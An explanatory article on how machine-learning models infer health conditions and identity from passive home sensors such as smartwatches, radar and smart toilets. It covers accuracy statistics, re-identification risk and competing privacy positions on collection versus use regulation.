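# Machine inference of health and identity from passive biometric sensing in private spaces

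## What passive biometric sensing is and how to read its results

Passive biometric sensing is the recording of signals from a person's body or movement without the person having to do anything. A smartwatch does this when it shines light into the wrist and measures what comes back. So does a pressure sensor under a mattress, a toilet that analyses urine, a speaker with an open microphone, or a Wi-Fi router whose radio waves bounce off people in the room. Machine-learning models use these signals to infer things about people, such as that the wearer may have high blood pressure or that the person in the kitchen is the grandmother. Developers pursue the technology mostly for health care at home, because ageing and chronic disease have raised demand for monitoring outside the clinic. It is contentious because people expect privacy at home, and because one recording can support many inferences,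 including some that nobody had in mind when they switched the device on.

Definitions of "passive" and "invisible" sensing vary. In their review of home sensors, *Unobtrusive Sensing at Home Towards Healthcare 5.0*, Oliveira, Simões and colleagues (2026) call monitoring passive when it happens automatically, with no participation or deliberate trigger. They use "invisible" only for sensors hidden in furniture or walls, which the person may not know are there. By these definitions, a radar unit behind a wall panel can be both, while a watch is passive but not invisible, since its wearer put it on.

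Passive sensing differs from a test that someone chooses to take. A patient who asks for a blood-pressure reading knows what the nurse is measuring and when it ends, and usually has a reason for asking. Passive recording starts before anyone has a question, may go on for years, and covers mostly people who are well. In the validation paper for its watch's hypertension alert, Apple (2025) describes the feature as "unlike a screening or diagnostic test" because it works in the background. But the wearer still receives a notice of possible disease, so the arithmetic of screening applies.

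### From a signal to a claim

Apple's alert is a useful example because the company has published each step. The watch's optical sensor detects the change in blood volume under the skin with each heartbeat, a technique called photoplethysmography (PPG). About every two hours, the software takes a 60-second segment if the motion sensor indicates that the wearer is sitting still. A neural network compresses the segment into an embedding, a list of numbers that the later steps use in place of the recording. Small linear models then convert the embedding into a risk score. Apple fitted these models on labelled data from 3,216 people, using readings from home blood-pressure cuffs as the reference. A small model trained on embeddings to make one particular inference is called a prediction head. Finally, the software drops scores from sleep, averages the rest over 30 days and notifies the wearer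 if the average is above a threshold.

The watch's notice is an inference, meaning a claim about something the sensor did not measure, in this case blood pressure, based on something it did. The statistical link between the two comes from the people in the training data and may hold less well for someone unlike them.

The neural network in the middle of this chain makes further inferences easier to add. Apple trained it on a large set of pulse recordings that included no blood-pressure data. A foundation model is a large model that developers train on unlabelled data and then adapt to many tasks. *Wearable Foundation Models Should Go Beyond Static Encoders* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training method. Developers cut the sensor stream into short windows and turn each into a token, a unit that the model can process. They hide 50% to 80% of the tokens and train the model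 to reconstruct them from the rest. The hidden tokens serve as the correct answers, so nobody has to record who was ill. To fill a gap in a night of heart-rate data, a model has to encode how heart rate changes with sleep and exertion and how this differs between people, and some of that information is also relevant to disease.

The other common method, contrastive training, moves the embeddings of related recordings closer together and those of unrelated recordings further apart. In one large wearable model that Wu and colleagues discuss, recordings count as related if they come from the same person, so training groups the embeddings by person.

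Developers then freeze the foundation model and train only heads. *Cardiovascular-Kidney-Metabolic Health Age Using Wearables and Blood Biomarkers* (2026) feeds 26 watch features per minute into a model pretrained on 40 million hours of Fitbit data, then uses the resulting embeddings of 384 numbers to predict the combined health of heart, kidneys and metabolism. A linear head on 384 numbers has 385 quantities to estimate, few enough for a modest group of people with known diagnoses. *WavesFM* (2026) compares a linear head on pretrained embeddings with three models that had to learn from the same labels how to combine a person's recordings over time. With only 1,000 labelled people, the linear head reached an average AUC (a measure explained below) of 0.719, and the best of the other three reached 0.667.

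A new claim therefore needs neither a new sensor nor new recordings from the people it concerns. Apple's alert arrived in September 2025 on watches the company had sold since 2023, though wearers have to set it up first. Writing the heads is also becoming automatic. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents wrote and tested them for Google's model SensorFM. Wu and colleagues object that most such models map short windows to fixed labels, which works poorly for illnesses that develop over months or years.

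### What the accuracy figures mean

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test does not flag. In Apple's validation study, 241 of the 585 participants with hypertension got an alert, a sensitivity of 41.2%. Of the 1,278 without it, 1,179 got no alert, a specificity of 92.3%. The alert threshold determines the balance between the two. Apple chose a threshold that limits false alarms, and as a result the alert misses more than half of the cases. The figures also depend on how doctors define hypertension, since 53 of the 99 false alarms went to people whose blood pressure was elevated but just below the hypertension range.

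The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a model scores a random person with the condition above a random person without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For predictions about the future, researchers often report the C-index instead, which uses the same scale. Among pairs of people in which one is known to have fallen ill first, it is the share in which the model gave that person the higher risk score.

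Someone who has just received an alert wants to know how likely they are to be ill, which none of these numbers measures. That likelihood is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the condition, and it depends heavily on how common the condition is. Suppose 1% of 10,000 people have a disease, and a test for it has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
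|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Well | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 flagged people are ill, or 8.3%. The test has not malfunctioned. There are 99 healthy people for every ill one, and a tenth of a very large group outnumbers nine tenths of a small one. If 10% of the 10,000 had the disease, the same test would give 900 true and 900 false alarms, and a flagged person's chance of being ill would be 50%. With p for the proportion of people who are ill, the general rule is:

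positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The watch alert shows the same effect in real populations. University of Utah Health's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch's Ability* (2026) summarises an analysis that applied Apple's error rates to US survey data on adults unaware of having hypertension. For someone under 30, an alert raises the probability of hypertension from 14% to 47%. For someone aged 60 or over, an alert raises it from 45% to 81%, while the absence of an alert lowers it only to 34%. MedTech Dive reported that, across all ages, about 69% of those alerted have the condition. That share is high partly because hypertension is common. If a prediction head for a rare disease had the same error rates, a much smaller share of its alerts would be correct.

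Repeated testing produces more false alarms. *Rates and predictors of hospital visits after “Possible AF” alerts* reports on a Japanese study in which 3,820 older adults with hypertension used a home heart monitor for three months. The device gave 1,700 of them at least one notice of possible atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and physicians confirmed it in 220 (13%) of those people. Passive devices repeat their test indefinitely. If each 30-day window of Apple's alert carried an independent 7.7% chance of a false alarm, about 62% of healthy wearers would have had one within a year. The real figure should be lower, since someone whose pulse looks normal one month will probably have a normal-looking pulse the next, but a specificity measured over a single window is a poor guide to how many false alarms to expect over years of wear.

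### Telling people apart

Recognising a person involves several tasks, and a good result on one does not carry over to another. Scagnetto (2026), in *Verification and Identification in ECG biometric on large-scale*, sets out the standard terms. Verification checks whether a recording matches one claimed identity, such as that of a watch's owner. Identification compares the recording with everyone on file to find out whose it is. In a closed-set test the right person is always on file, while in an open-set test, as in a home with visitors, the person may be a stranger whom the system must reject.

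Researchers usually measure the accuracy of verification by the equal error rate, which is the error rate when a system is set to reject genuine users as often as it accepts impostors. For identification, they measure how often the first match is correct. On hospital electrocardiograms (ECGs) from about 20,000 people, Scagnetto's model had an equal error rate of 2.5%, but its first match was wrong 19% of the time.

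The gap comes from the size of the group. Each additional person on file adds a chance that a stranger's recording will match more closely than the right person's. If the threshold lets through one impostor in 1,000, a search among 20,000 strangers yields about 20 false matches, while a search among the three other members of a household yields almost none. *ECG Biometrics with ArcFace-Inception* (Scagnetto, 2026) tested groups of different sizes. With two recordings per person, the top match was correct 75.2% of the time among 500 people and 65.5% among 7,000. With seven recordings per person, these figures rose to 92.2% and 87.7%. A home device benefits from having few people to tell apart and many recordings of each, but its signal is much poorer than that of a hospital ECG with electrodes on the chest and limbs.

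*Federated Learning in Offline and Online EMG Decoding* (2025), a study of muscle signals, defines linkability as the ability to tell whether two items come from the same source. Two unnamed nights of breathing data may be linkable without anyone knowing whose they are. But if the two are linked, attaching a name to one identifies both. This is re-identification, the linking of data stripped of names back to the person they came from. A model can make this possible without being trained to do it. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) tested several pretrained brain-scan models, none built to recognise patients, and one of the riskiest had a re-identification rate above 90% on both datasets. Brain scans are far richer than anything a home sensor records, so the result shows that embeddings can carry identifying information but doesn't establish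 that a watch's embeddings do.

### Why some tests flatter a model

Many published results come from recordings made in one sitting. The electrodes stay in place and posture hardly changes, so a model can recognise people by these conditions instead of by their bodies. *Learning Cardiac Features* (Thiebaud, Chauchat and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in ECGs from hospital exercise tests. A model that processed all ECG channels together had an equal error rate of 1.7% within a session and 16.4% when the recordings came from different sessions, typically about a year apart. For a model that scored each channel separately, and so could not rely on the pattern of electrode placement, the rate rose from 1.0% to 5.6%. Part of the identity signal therefore lasts between sessions, and part was an artefact of the session. Smartwatches have similar problems. *Exploring Reliable PPG Authentication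 on Smartwatches in Daily Scenarios* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an equal error rate of 3.5% at best for the watch's pulse signal, and names movement and changes in the body over time as obstacles to reliable daily use.

A related flaw affects health claims. In *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026) re-examined a widely used dataset for detecting Parkinson's disease by voice, with 195 recordings of 32 people. When they split the recordings at random, the same people appeared in both the training and test data, and the AUC was 0.892. When they kept each person's recordings in only one of the two sets, it fell to 0.693. Under the random split, the model was partly recognising voices whose diagnoses were already in its training data, which inflated the AUC. In a second dataset, with about 140 recordings from each of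 42 patients, the voice model's severity estimates for new patients were no more accurate than giving everyone the average score.

It also helps to check a study's sample size before its headline figure. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) cites earlier work on clinical speech models in which smaller studies reported higher accuracy, a pattern that chance and selective publication can easily produce. A figure is more believable when the model was tested on people and days that were not in its training data. *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (2026), an audit of foundation models for brain waves, tests on unseen people and leaves a time gap between training and test recordings.

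### The parties

Two of the four parties that recur in disputes over this technology are the buyer and the bystander. The buyer chooses the device and usually accepts its terms. A bystander is anyone sensed by a device that someone else chose and controls, such as a visitor, a cleaner, a child or even the buyer's partner. The number of bystanders depends on the sensor. A watch records its wearer, whereas a simple radar picks up everyone who moves in front of it, and Oliveira and colleagues list echoes from other people among its technical problems.

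The maker builds the sensor, trains the models and sets the threshold, and so determines how many cases the system misses and how many healthy people it wrongly flags. The data may later go to researchers, insurers, employers, the police or a company that buys the maker. These recipients often want the data for a purpose other than the one for which the maker collected them, which is called secondary use. What recipients can do depends on which stage of processing their data come from. A single alert gives them one claim, which may be false, while recordings or embeddings let them train new heads and try to link the data to other data.

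## Three views of health sensing at home

People who agree about how these sensors work can still disagree about whether to allow them. Some doctors, engineers and officials want them in as many homes as possible, because continuous recording may help detect disease early and adults are free to accept it. Some privacy advocates would restrict collection itself, by keeping sensors out of certain rooms or keeping raw recordings inside the house. Others, many of them legal scholars, would allow most sensors but control what companies infer from the data and how they use the results. These camps overlap, and two of them use arguments from the theorist Helen Nissenbaum.

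### The case for monitoring

Doctors see most people for a few minutes a year, so a disease that starts between visits can go unnoticed for months. Sanjiv Gambhir, a Stanford radiologist, wanted to fill that gap with a toilet that checks urine and stool for signs of illness. Armitage (2020), in *'Smart toilet' monitors for signs of disease*, quotes him as saying, "unlike wearables, you can't take it off." A smartwatch records nothing while charging, and its owner may stop wearing it. Everyone has to use a toilet, so a sensor there leaves fewer gaps in the record and requires no change of habit.

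A long record also lets a model compare people with their own past. Doctors usually judge a reading against a range typical of the population, which is wide because healthy people differ. Suppose resting pulse varies between healthy people with a standard deviation of 10 beats a minute, while one person's pulse varies from day to day with a standard deviation of only 3. If that person's pulse is normally at the population average and rises by 9 beats, a doctor meeting them for the first time would see nothing unusual, since the reading is within one standard deviation of the average. But the rise is three of the person's own standard deviations, which chance would produce on about one day in 740. Advocates therefore want sensors running before anyone is ill, so that the record includes a healthy baseline.

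Gambhir had particular users in mind, such as people with an inherited risk of prostate cancer or kidney failure. He planned to match the tests to the person, testing for glucose in someone with diabetes and for blood in someone prone to bladder cancer. Matching also raises the positive predictive value of each alert.

The case is also strong for older people who live alone. Nobody is there to notice if they drink too little or get up more often at night, and a device that needs charging is of little use to someone who forgets to charge it. Hermsen, Verbiest and colleagues (2023), in *Perceived Use Cases, Barriers, and Requirements for a Smart Health-Tracking Toilet Seat*, give the example of dehydration, which affects 20% to 30% of older people and shows in the colour and density of urine. Sensors in their homes also pick up few other people, mainly carers and guests.

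US Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told a House subcommittee in June 2025 that his vision was "that every American is wearing a wearable within four years" (Arias, 2025, *RFK Jr to encourage Americans to use 'wearable' tech*). He was answering a congressman's question at a budget hearing, according to Gizmodo. He announced an advertising campaign, so the plan was to persuade people rather than compel them. In remarks quoted by Fortune (2025), he gave as one benefit that wearers can see how food affects their glucose and heart rate as they eat. By early July he had qualified the idea, telling Axios that wearables are "not for everyone because of concerns like cost and personal privacy".

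False alarms are a difficulty. If a device tracks ten independent signals and raises an alert whenever one of them rises three standard deviations above its baseline, a healthy user will set off an alert about every 74 days. A medical practice with 1,000 such patients would receive 13 or 14 false alerts a day. Gambhir answered that the toilet makes no diagnosis and in many cases would never report to its user. An app would alert the care team, who would decide whether to test further. That spares the user some worry but passes the work to clinicians. Only trials can show whether the extra tests find treatable disease early enough to justify that work.

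The appeal to choice also fits poorly with Gambhir's comparison. A toilet makes a good sensor because nobody can avoid using it, so an adult who installs one commits everyone who uses the bathroom. His team surveyed 300 prospective users, and about 37% were "somewhat comfortable" with the idea and 15% "very comfortable". If partners' attitudes were unrelated, both partners would be at least somewhat comfortable in only about 27% of couples. Partners probably agree more often than that, but many households would still be divided.

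Developers can reply that they should ask everyone for consent, as Hermsen and colleagues did. Their team lent a sensor-equipped seat to 30 households for two weeks and required written consent from every member, with parents consenting for children. Anyone who did not want to take part in the research could still use the seat, and the team deleted their data after the measurement period. The 31 active participants mostly found the seat easy to live with, and most considered control over their own data essential. But they differed greatly in whether they let other people use the seat or even know about it. They had also volunteered out of interest in the technology, and researchers had visited each home to collect signatures, which a company selling seats in a shop does not do. The seat also recorded people who had declined to take part, even though the team later deleted their data.

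### The case for limiting collection

Those who would limit collection start from the idea that a home is where people can rest, argue, be ill or try things out without an audience. The US Supreme Court protected that expectation against police use of a thermal camera in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001). Julie Cohen, a legal scholar, argues in *What Privacy Is For* that a loss of privacy harms "individuals, but not only individuals", because a society's political and intellectual life depends on people having room to experiment.

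The expectation of privacy at home is more recent than it may seem. *In the Medical Privacy of One's Own Home* (2024), a book chapter on digital home care, traces it partly to hallways, which became common in the eighteenth century, so people no longer had to walk through one another's bedrooms. Electrical appliances later replaced servants, removing a source of gossip. According to the chapter, privacy at home is a strong cultural expectation with weak legal support. In the United States, the constitutional protection restrains the government but does little to restrain a company whose device the resident has allowed into the home.

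Brookman and Hans (2013), of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, make a more practical argument in *Why Collection Matters*. They claim that people have an interest in whether a company holds their data at all, even before anyone misuses it. They name five dangers. Outsiders may steal the data. Employees may look at it, as a Google engineer did when he spied on teenagers' accounts. The company may find a new use for it, or the government may demand it. And people who know that someone may be watching may speak and act less freely.

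Brookman and Hans argue that a company can fully prevent only one of these dangers, new uses of the data, and only while its policy and ownership stay the same. They cite the failed online toy shop Toysmart as a warning about what happens to data when a business dissolves and sells its assets. The maker of a smart toilet could therefore promise in good faith never to sell its records and still lose them to a thief, surrender them under a court order or pass them to a buyer. The argument is older than foundation models, but they strengthen it by making it easier to put stored recordings to new uses.

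In *Helen Nissenbaum on Regulating Data Collection and Use*, Schneier (2016) reports another argument, from a lecture by Nissenbaum, a privacy theorist at Cornell Tech. She draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere in the other's affairs. On this account, a company with years of someone's bathroom records has power over them even if it never uses the records, so a rule against misuse does not remove that power.

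The camp's most distinctive argument concerns bystanders. A cleaner or a visiting child cannot remove a radar unit in the wall, has not agreed to any terms and may never learn that a model has made an inference about them. Rights to object or correct are of little use to people who don't know about the inference, and they would not need those rights if the device never recorded them.

The two usual proposals are to keep raw signals on a device in the house and to keep sensors out of bedrooms and bathrooms. Under the first, only an alert leaves the device, so the maker has no recording to lose, misuse or hand over. However, a controlling partner may still have access to the device, and a guest cannot check where the data go. Brookman and Hans make a similar point about companies' internal controls, which do little to reassure users because users cannot see them. The second proposal is cruder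 but easier to check. It also rules out the smart toilet and the benefits Gambhir hoped it would bring.

The main objection to limiting collection is that it can make care worse. *In the Medical Privacy of One's Own Home* points out that good care depends on data moving between people, for instance when a doctor treats one patient by learning from another with similar symptoms. It also offers a counterexample to the idea that the home is special. Since 1961, heart patients have worn Holter monitors, portable devices that record the heart's rhythm during daily life, without notable privacy incidents. The paper attributes this to the fact that everyone who handled the recordings was in a health-care relationship and had a duty of confidentiality. Health data collected at home now also goes to recipients outside such relationships.

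The chapter also questions whether refusing collection protects the person who refuses. If enough similar people agree to be studied, a model trained on their data can be used to draw conclusions about someone who opted out. This limit is real but only partial for home sensing, because some inferences need a fresh signal from the body. A model trained on other people's gait can't be used to infer anything specific about a particular woman's gait until a sensor records her walking, so keeping the sensor out still prevents that inference.

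In *Deregulating Collection*, Nissenbaum (2017) answers the complaint about lost benefits. She uses the term "big data exceptionalism" for the view that data science is so valuable that society must give up limits on collection and regulate only use. She argues that this view suits the business model of the dominant companies, and that unlimited collection does not guarantee the promised benefits. Brookman and Hans make the weaker claim that the interest in not being recorded should count, even though a legitimate commercial interest will sometimes outweigh it. The Holter monitor supports them better than it first appears to, because its collection was also limited. A doctor prescribed it to answer a question, and the patient wore it for a set period and then returned it.

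### The case for regulating inferences and uses

Susan Landau, a computer security scholar, explains why many people have turned to rules about which uses of data are acceptable. The older model of privacy protection relied on telling people about data collection and asking their permission for new uses. Landau (2015) argues that notice makes little sense when devices gather many small pieces of information, and that consent "is no longer realistic" because it would require so many complex decisions. A household with a watch, a speaker, a mattress sensor and a router would face such decisions constantly.

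Nissenbaum's influential theory of contextual integrity defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information (*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, 2019). Collecting or sharing data is therefore not a violation in itself. A flow is appropriate if it follows the norms of the part of social life it belongs to, such as health care, education or friendship. A full statement of such a norm specifies five things: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the condition on which it passes, which she calls the transmission principle. Consent is one possible condition, and others include confidentiality, legal compulsion and sale.

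The five parameters show why a Holter monitor and a watch can record much the same heartbeat and raise different concerns.

| | Holter monitor from a doctor | Watch from a shop |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Patient | Customer |
| Sender | Laboratory that fitted the monitor | Watch and its app |
| Recipient | Doctor who ordered the test | Maker, and anyone its terms allow |
| Type of information | Heart rhythm over a set period | Pulse and movement for years, and what models infer from them |
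| Transmission principle | In confidence, for treatment | On terms the customer accepted |

A law based only on whether the data concern the heart, or whether the wearer agreed, would treat the two alike. Some evidence suggests that ordinary people distinguish between them. Nissenbaum cites two large survey experiments that varied the details of short scenarios and found that people's privacy expectations depended on all five parameters. Bourgeus, Vandercruysse and Verhulst, in *Understanding contextual expectations for sharing wearables' data*, used the same method to study wearables, with 500 participants. *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research* (2024) uses the transfer of fitness-tracker data into health care as its worked example.

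Breaking an established norm counts against a new practice but does not make it wrong, since some new flows of information do a great deal of good. Nissenbaum would next weigh the interests of those affected, then wider values such as autonomy and fairness, and finally the purposes of the context. Confidentiality serves the purposes of health care as well as the patient's comfort, because people who fear where their results will go may lie to their doctors or stay away, which harms their own health and sometimes other people's. Those purposes can also count against the patient's wishes, as when doctors report an infectious disease to public health officials.

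Nissenbaum acknowledges that raw sensor data expose a weakness in the theory of contextual integrity (CI). Norms attach to meaningful kinds of information, such as a diagnosis or a salary, but the pulses from a motion detector have no meaning until someone analyses them. "Absent a semantics, they escape CI's privacy norms entirely," she writes. Embeddings are an extreme case because they are not a recognisable type of information until a prediction head turns them into a claim.

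One way around the problem is to regulate the inferences drawn from the data. *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, a 2019 paper by the Oxford researchers Wachter and Mittelstadt, argues that European data protection law gives people some control over the data that go into an analysis but very little over the conclusions. It proposes adding a right to that law to cover "high-risk inferences". An inference would qualify if it invades privacy or damages reputation, or is likely to. It would also qualify if it is used for an important decision and is hard to verify because it is a prediction or an opinion.

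If an insurer bought gait data from a home sensor and used it to predict which customers will develop dementia, the prediction would be high-risk because nobody could check it when the insurer set the premium. Before using the model widely, the insurer would have to explain why the way people walk at home is an acceptable basis for the inference, and why a prediction of dementia is relevant and acceptable in setting premiums. It would also have to show that the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. For a sensor company, this last requirement would mean publishing figures like those in Apple's validation study.

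Afterwards, the customer could challenge the result. For example, the customer could use a cuff to correct a watch's false reading of high blood pressure. But a forecast of dementia in ten years' time cannot be checked, so the customer could only argue that the data were irrelevant or incomplete. Wachter and Mittelstadt do not want to force companies to change their conclusions, and they concede that trade secrets and intellectual property would hinder disclosure. The idea has a precedent in a German law from 2010 that is no longer in force. It required credit scorers to use scientifically sound methods and relevant data, and forbade them to score people on their address alone.

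In *Data Is What Data Does*, Solove (2024) criticizes a different part of existing law, the lists of "sensitive" data that receive extra protection. Most such lists include health data but not the output of a hallway motion sensor, even though that output can reveal frequent trips to the bathroom at night, which can point to diabetes or prostate trouble. If the law ignores such inferences, companies can avoid the extra protection by using ordinary data as a proxy. If it treats all data that allow such inferences as sensitive, nearly all data are sensitive and the category no longer distinguishes some data from the rest. Solove concludes that "nothing meaningful for regulation can be determined solely by looking at the data itself", and that protection should be proportionate to the harm and risk of what people do with data. He includes collection among the things that can create risk, so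 his argument does not imply that companies may record whatever they like.

The usual objection to regulating use is that companies would judge themselves. In O'Reilly's *In the age of connected devices*, the Berkeley privacy scholar Chris Hoofnagle predicts that businesses would collect everything if the law dropped limits on collection and let them decide which uses are harmful. Supporters of regulating use can reply that businesses don't have to make that decision. The same article points to US statutes in which the government specifies the uses, including one that stops employers and health insurers from basing decisions on genetic data. Wachter and Mittelstadt say that companies should not be the only ones to assess how invasive their inferences are. *In the Medical Privacy of One's Own Home* favours state laws that would give makers of home health devices duties of confidentiality like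 a doctor's.

These replies address who decides, but they do less about theft, dishonest employees and government demands, which are all risks because the data are stored. Nissenbaum, whose theory this camp draws on heavily, will not rely on use rules alone, partly for that reason. She has still become more open to adding use to her theory as a sixth parameter, because a company can now obtain data by buying the firm that holds them, even where a direct transfer would break the rules.

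### What the disagreement turns on

Much of this dispute depends on facts, starting with accuracy, which matters to each camp differently. Monitoring is justified only if its alerts are right often enough to be worth acting on. A right to reasonable inferences requires error rates that an outsider can measure. Better accuracy does not reassure people who want to be unobserved at home, because a more accurate sensor reveals more about them.

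The drawbacks of each position depend on whether monitoring improves health. If early alerts lead to longer or healthier lives, a ban on bathroom sensors would leave some people in worse health. If they do not, there is little reason to record healthy people for years, and Gambhir's argument applies only to patients with known risks. Technical safeguards could reduce the disagreement. A device that kept raw data in the house without losing accuracy would satisfy many people who want monitoring and many who want less data collection, but only if its protections withstood attacks.

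Disputes about consent are harder to settle with evidence, because the camps disagree about what consent should achieve. Advocates of monitoring treat an adult's agreement as nearly sufficient. Landau thinks meaningful agreement is no longer practical at this scale. Neither Landau nor the advocates explain whether a buyer's consent can cover a guest.

In practice, the camps disagree most about police access. Brookman and Hans call government access "arguably the most significant threat", and a company's promise about how it will use data does not bind a court. Doctors' duties of confidentiality do not automatically extend to the companies that make watches and toilets, and in many cases the company itself wrote the terms that protect a user's data.

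## What a smart toilet can tell about health, drugs and identity

How much people would lose from a ban on bathroom sensors depends on what smart toilets can measure. Some devices test urine with chemicals, some only photograph the contents of the bowl, and some record signals through the seated user's skin. Most products on sale in 2026 rely on photographs, which limits what they can detect.

### How the sensors work

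Chemical test strips give the most specific readings. A strip carries small pads, each of which changes colour when it touches a particular substance, such as protein or blood. *A mountable toilet system for personalized health monitoring* (Park, Won and colleagues, 2020) describes the machine that Gambhir's team at Stanford built to use them. When a motion sensor detected urine, a small conveyor belt pushed a strip into the stream, then pulled it back into a dark box, where a camera recorded the colours of ten pads as they developed. According to the paper's supplement, the team had not yet built these parts into the toilet itself.

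To see what frequent testing might add, two participants used strips by hand for a month and took 133 and 42 readings. One had a urinary tract infection during the month, and her readings for white and red blood cells responded to antibiotics. One known infection is not enough to estimate how often a toilet would find an infection early. Some home strip readers are not passive. *Validation of a new portable measurement method for home use* describes a handheld device with which a man urinates into a cup that holds the strip, and a code on the cup identifies him.

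Doctors measure urine flow because a weak stream can be a sign of prostate trouble. Park and colleagues estimated it from video, with two cameras at right angles taking 240 frames a second. Two views let the software work out how far away the stream is, which matters because a near stream covers more pixels than a distant one. The software also has to correct for speed, since a slow drop appears in more frames than a fast one and would count more often. It compares the top and bottom of the picture to find how many frames a drop takes to fall between them:

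volume ∝ (sum of depth-corrected stream pixels) / (frames a drop takes to fall)

If two streams produce the same pixel total, but drops take four frames to fall in one and eight in the other, the slower stream carried half the volume. In *An Emerging Trend of At-Home Uroflowmetry*, Tsai, Tsai and colleagues (2025) designed a home meter that senses vibration instead of using a camera.

Image models usually classify stool by the Bristol stool form scale, which runs from type 1 (separate hard lumps) to type 7 (entirely liquid). Types 1 and 2 suggest constipation, types 3 to 5 are normal, and types 6 and 7 suggest diarrhoea. The Stanford team took an existing neural network, trained on ordinary photographs, and retrained a small part of it on stool images. It sorted new images into these three groups with an AUC above 0.91 for each, and did about as well as medical students the team had trained.

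Its reference labels were less reliable than that figure suggests. Two physicians rated the same 2,362 images and agreed on the type for 75% and on the broad group for 90%. But most of the images were normal, and many of the disagreements were between normal and constipated. One physician put 60 images in the constipated range, and the other put the same 60 there, plus 148 more. A model that copied the first physician perfectly would therefore miss most of the constipation the second one saw.

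A toilet seat can also monitor the heart. Oliveira and colleagues describe a research seat with three steel electrodes for an ECG, an optical pulse sensor, and a sensor for the body's slight recoil at each heartbeat. It estimates heart rate, blood oxygen, blood pressure, weight and the volume of blood pumped per beat. The company Casana now owns the seat, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2023 for heart rate and blood oxygen only. The prototype that Hermsen and colleagues lent to households also had a thermometer and a breathing sensor.

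### Telling users apart

A shared toilet has to assign each visit to a person, or a test that finds blood in one user's urine could end up in another's record. The Stanford prototype of 2020 had a fingerprint reader on the flush lever. As Armitage explains, the person who flushes may not be the one who used the toilet, and some toilets flush automatically. The team therefore added a camera that photographed the creases around the anus, a pattern they called an "analprint". They planned for users to register both prints at a hospital. If the two prints matched different people, the system would flag the record and notify the users and their clinicians.

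The evidence for the analprint is slight. According to extracts from the paper on Boing Boing (2020), ten participants tested the fingerprint reader 410 times, but the analprint test used only 18 video clips from 11 people. The team matched second clips from seven people against ten stored references. A pixel-by-pixel comparison and a neural network both chose the right person every time, while a measure of structural similarity was right for four of the seven. Seven correct matches are weak evidence, since a method that is right only 65% of the time would get all seven about once in 20 attempts. Everyone in the test was also on file, so the result does not show whether the camera would reject a guest. The same images can show haemorrhoids or a fissure, so a camera installed for identification would also collect health data.

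The team surveyed 300 people from Stanford email lists, 44% of whom had doctoral or professional degrees. Only 36% of respondents would be comfortable with a camera that photographed both stool and anus, compared with 75% for one that photographed stool alone.

Five years later, some of the same researchers argued that a toilet could recognise people by their habits. In *AI‐Driven Defecation Analysis by Smart Healthcare Toilet*, Song, Kwon and colleagues (2025) recorded 55 bowel movements by 11 healthy adults over five weeks and described each one by 11 traits. Six concern timing, such as the hour of the day and the wait before the first stool. Three describe the stool, and the other two are whether the person wipes sitting or standing and whether they urinate before or after the first stool. After removing ten events as statistical outliers, the team concluded that the other 45 allowed "high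 participant differentiation".

The team did not test whether a model could name the person behind a new event. They used t-SNE, a method that draws a map on which similar items lie close together, and measured how well each person's events clustered on it. For each event, the silhouette score compares a, the average distance to the same person's other events, with b, the average distance to the events of the nearest other person:

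s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score of 1 means people are perfectly separated, and a score below 0 means an event lies closer to someone else's events than to the person's own. The best average score was 0.343. An event with that score is about two-thirds as far from the same person's events as from the nearest other person's, so the clusters were loose.

Even 0.343 is probably too high. Song and colleagues scored 1,981 combinations of traits on the same 45 events and reported the best, which could have scored well partly by chance. They also removed outliers, which made people look more regular than they are. The method has no standard way to place a new event on an existing map, which a working identification system would need.

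Most of the separation seems to come from the two habits. Without them, the best combination of timing and stool shape scored −0.055. Two yes-or-no habits can sort people into at most four groups, which is too few to identify 11 people but might be enough to tell one partner from another. Stool itself may be a poor way to tell members of a household apart. The team followed five participants for up to 22 days, including a couple who both had persistent diarrhoea.

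The study makes it plausible that bathroom habits carry some information about who is present, but it does not show that they can identify anyone. Song and colleagues acknowledge a high risk of overfitting, which means the pattern may fit these 11 people and no others. Two of the researchers co-founded a company that is developing similar technology.

Commercial devices use simpler methods to identify users. Kohler's Dekoda, a camera that clips onto the bowl, comes with a fingerprint reader on a remote control, so users identify themselves deliberately, according to Digital Camera World's *Are you enough of a camera nerd*. TrueLoo, a camera-equipped seat for care homes, goes in a resident's private bathroom and has a button that guests can press to stop the camera from recording images for one visit. The system still logs that someone used the toilet, and the button protects only guests who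 know what it is for.

### Keeping records in a care home

TrueLoo is also one of the few such devices tested outside a laboratory. In *Using the TrueLoo Smart Device to Record Toileting Sessions in Older Adults*, Glenn, Sarmadi and colleagues (2024) analysed three days of data from 52 residents of a nursing facility in Dallas, aged 63 to 101. The residents had agreed to join the commercial programme that collected the data, and the researchers did not need separate consent for the study. At least one author was affiliated with Toi Labs, which makes the seat.

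The seat takes 1.2 images a second while someone sits or stands at the toilet, and a model classifies whether the images show urine or stool. The system logged 630 visits with urine and 153 with stool, while staff recorded 46 and 116. Staff often entered records from memory towards the end of a shift. An automatic log could therefore help them notice that a resident has had no bowel movement for several days, even if it contains some mistakes.

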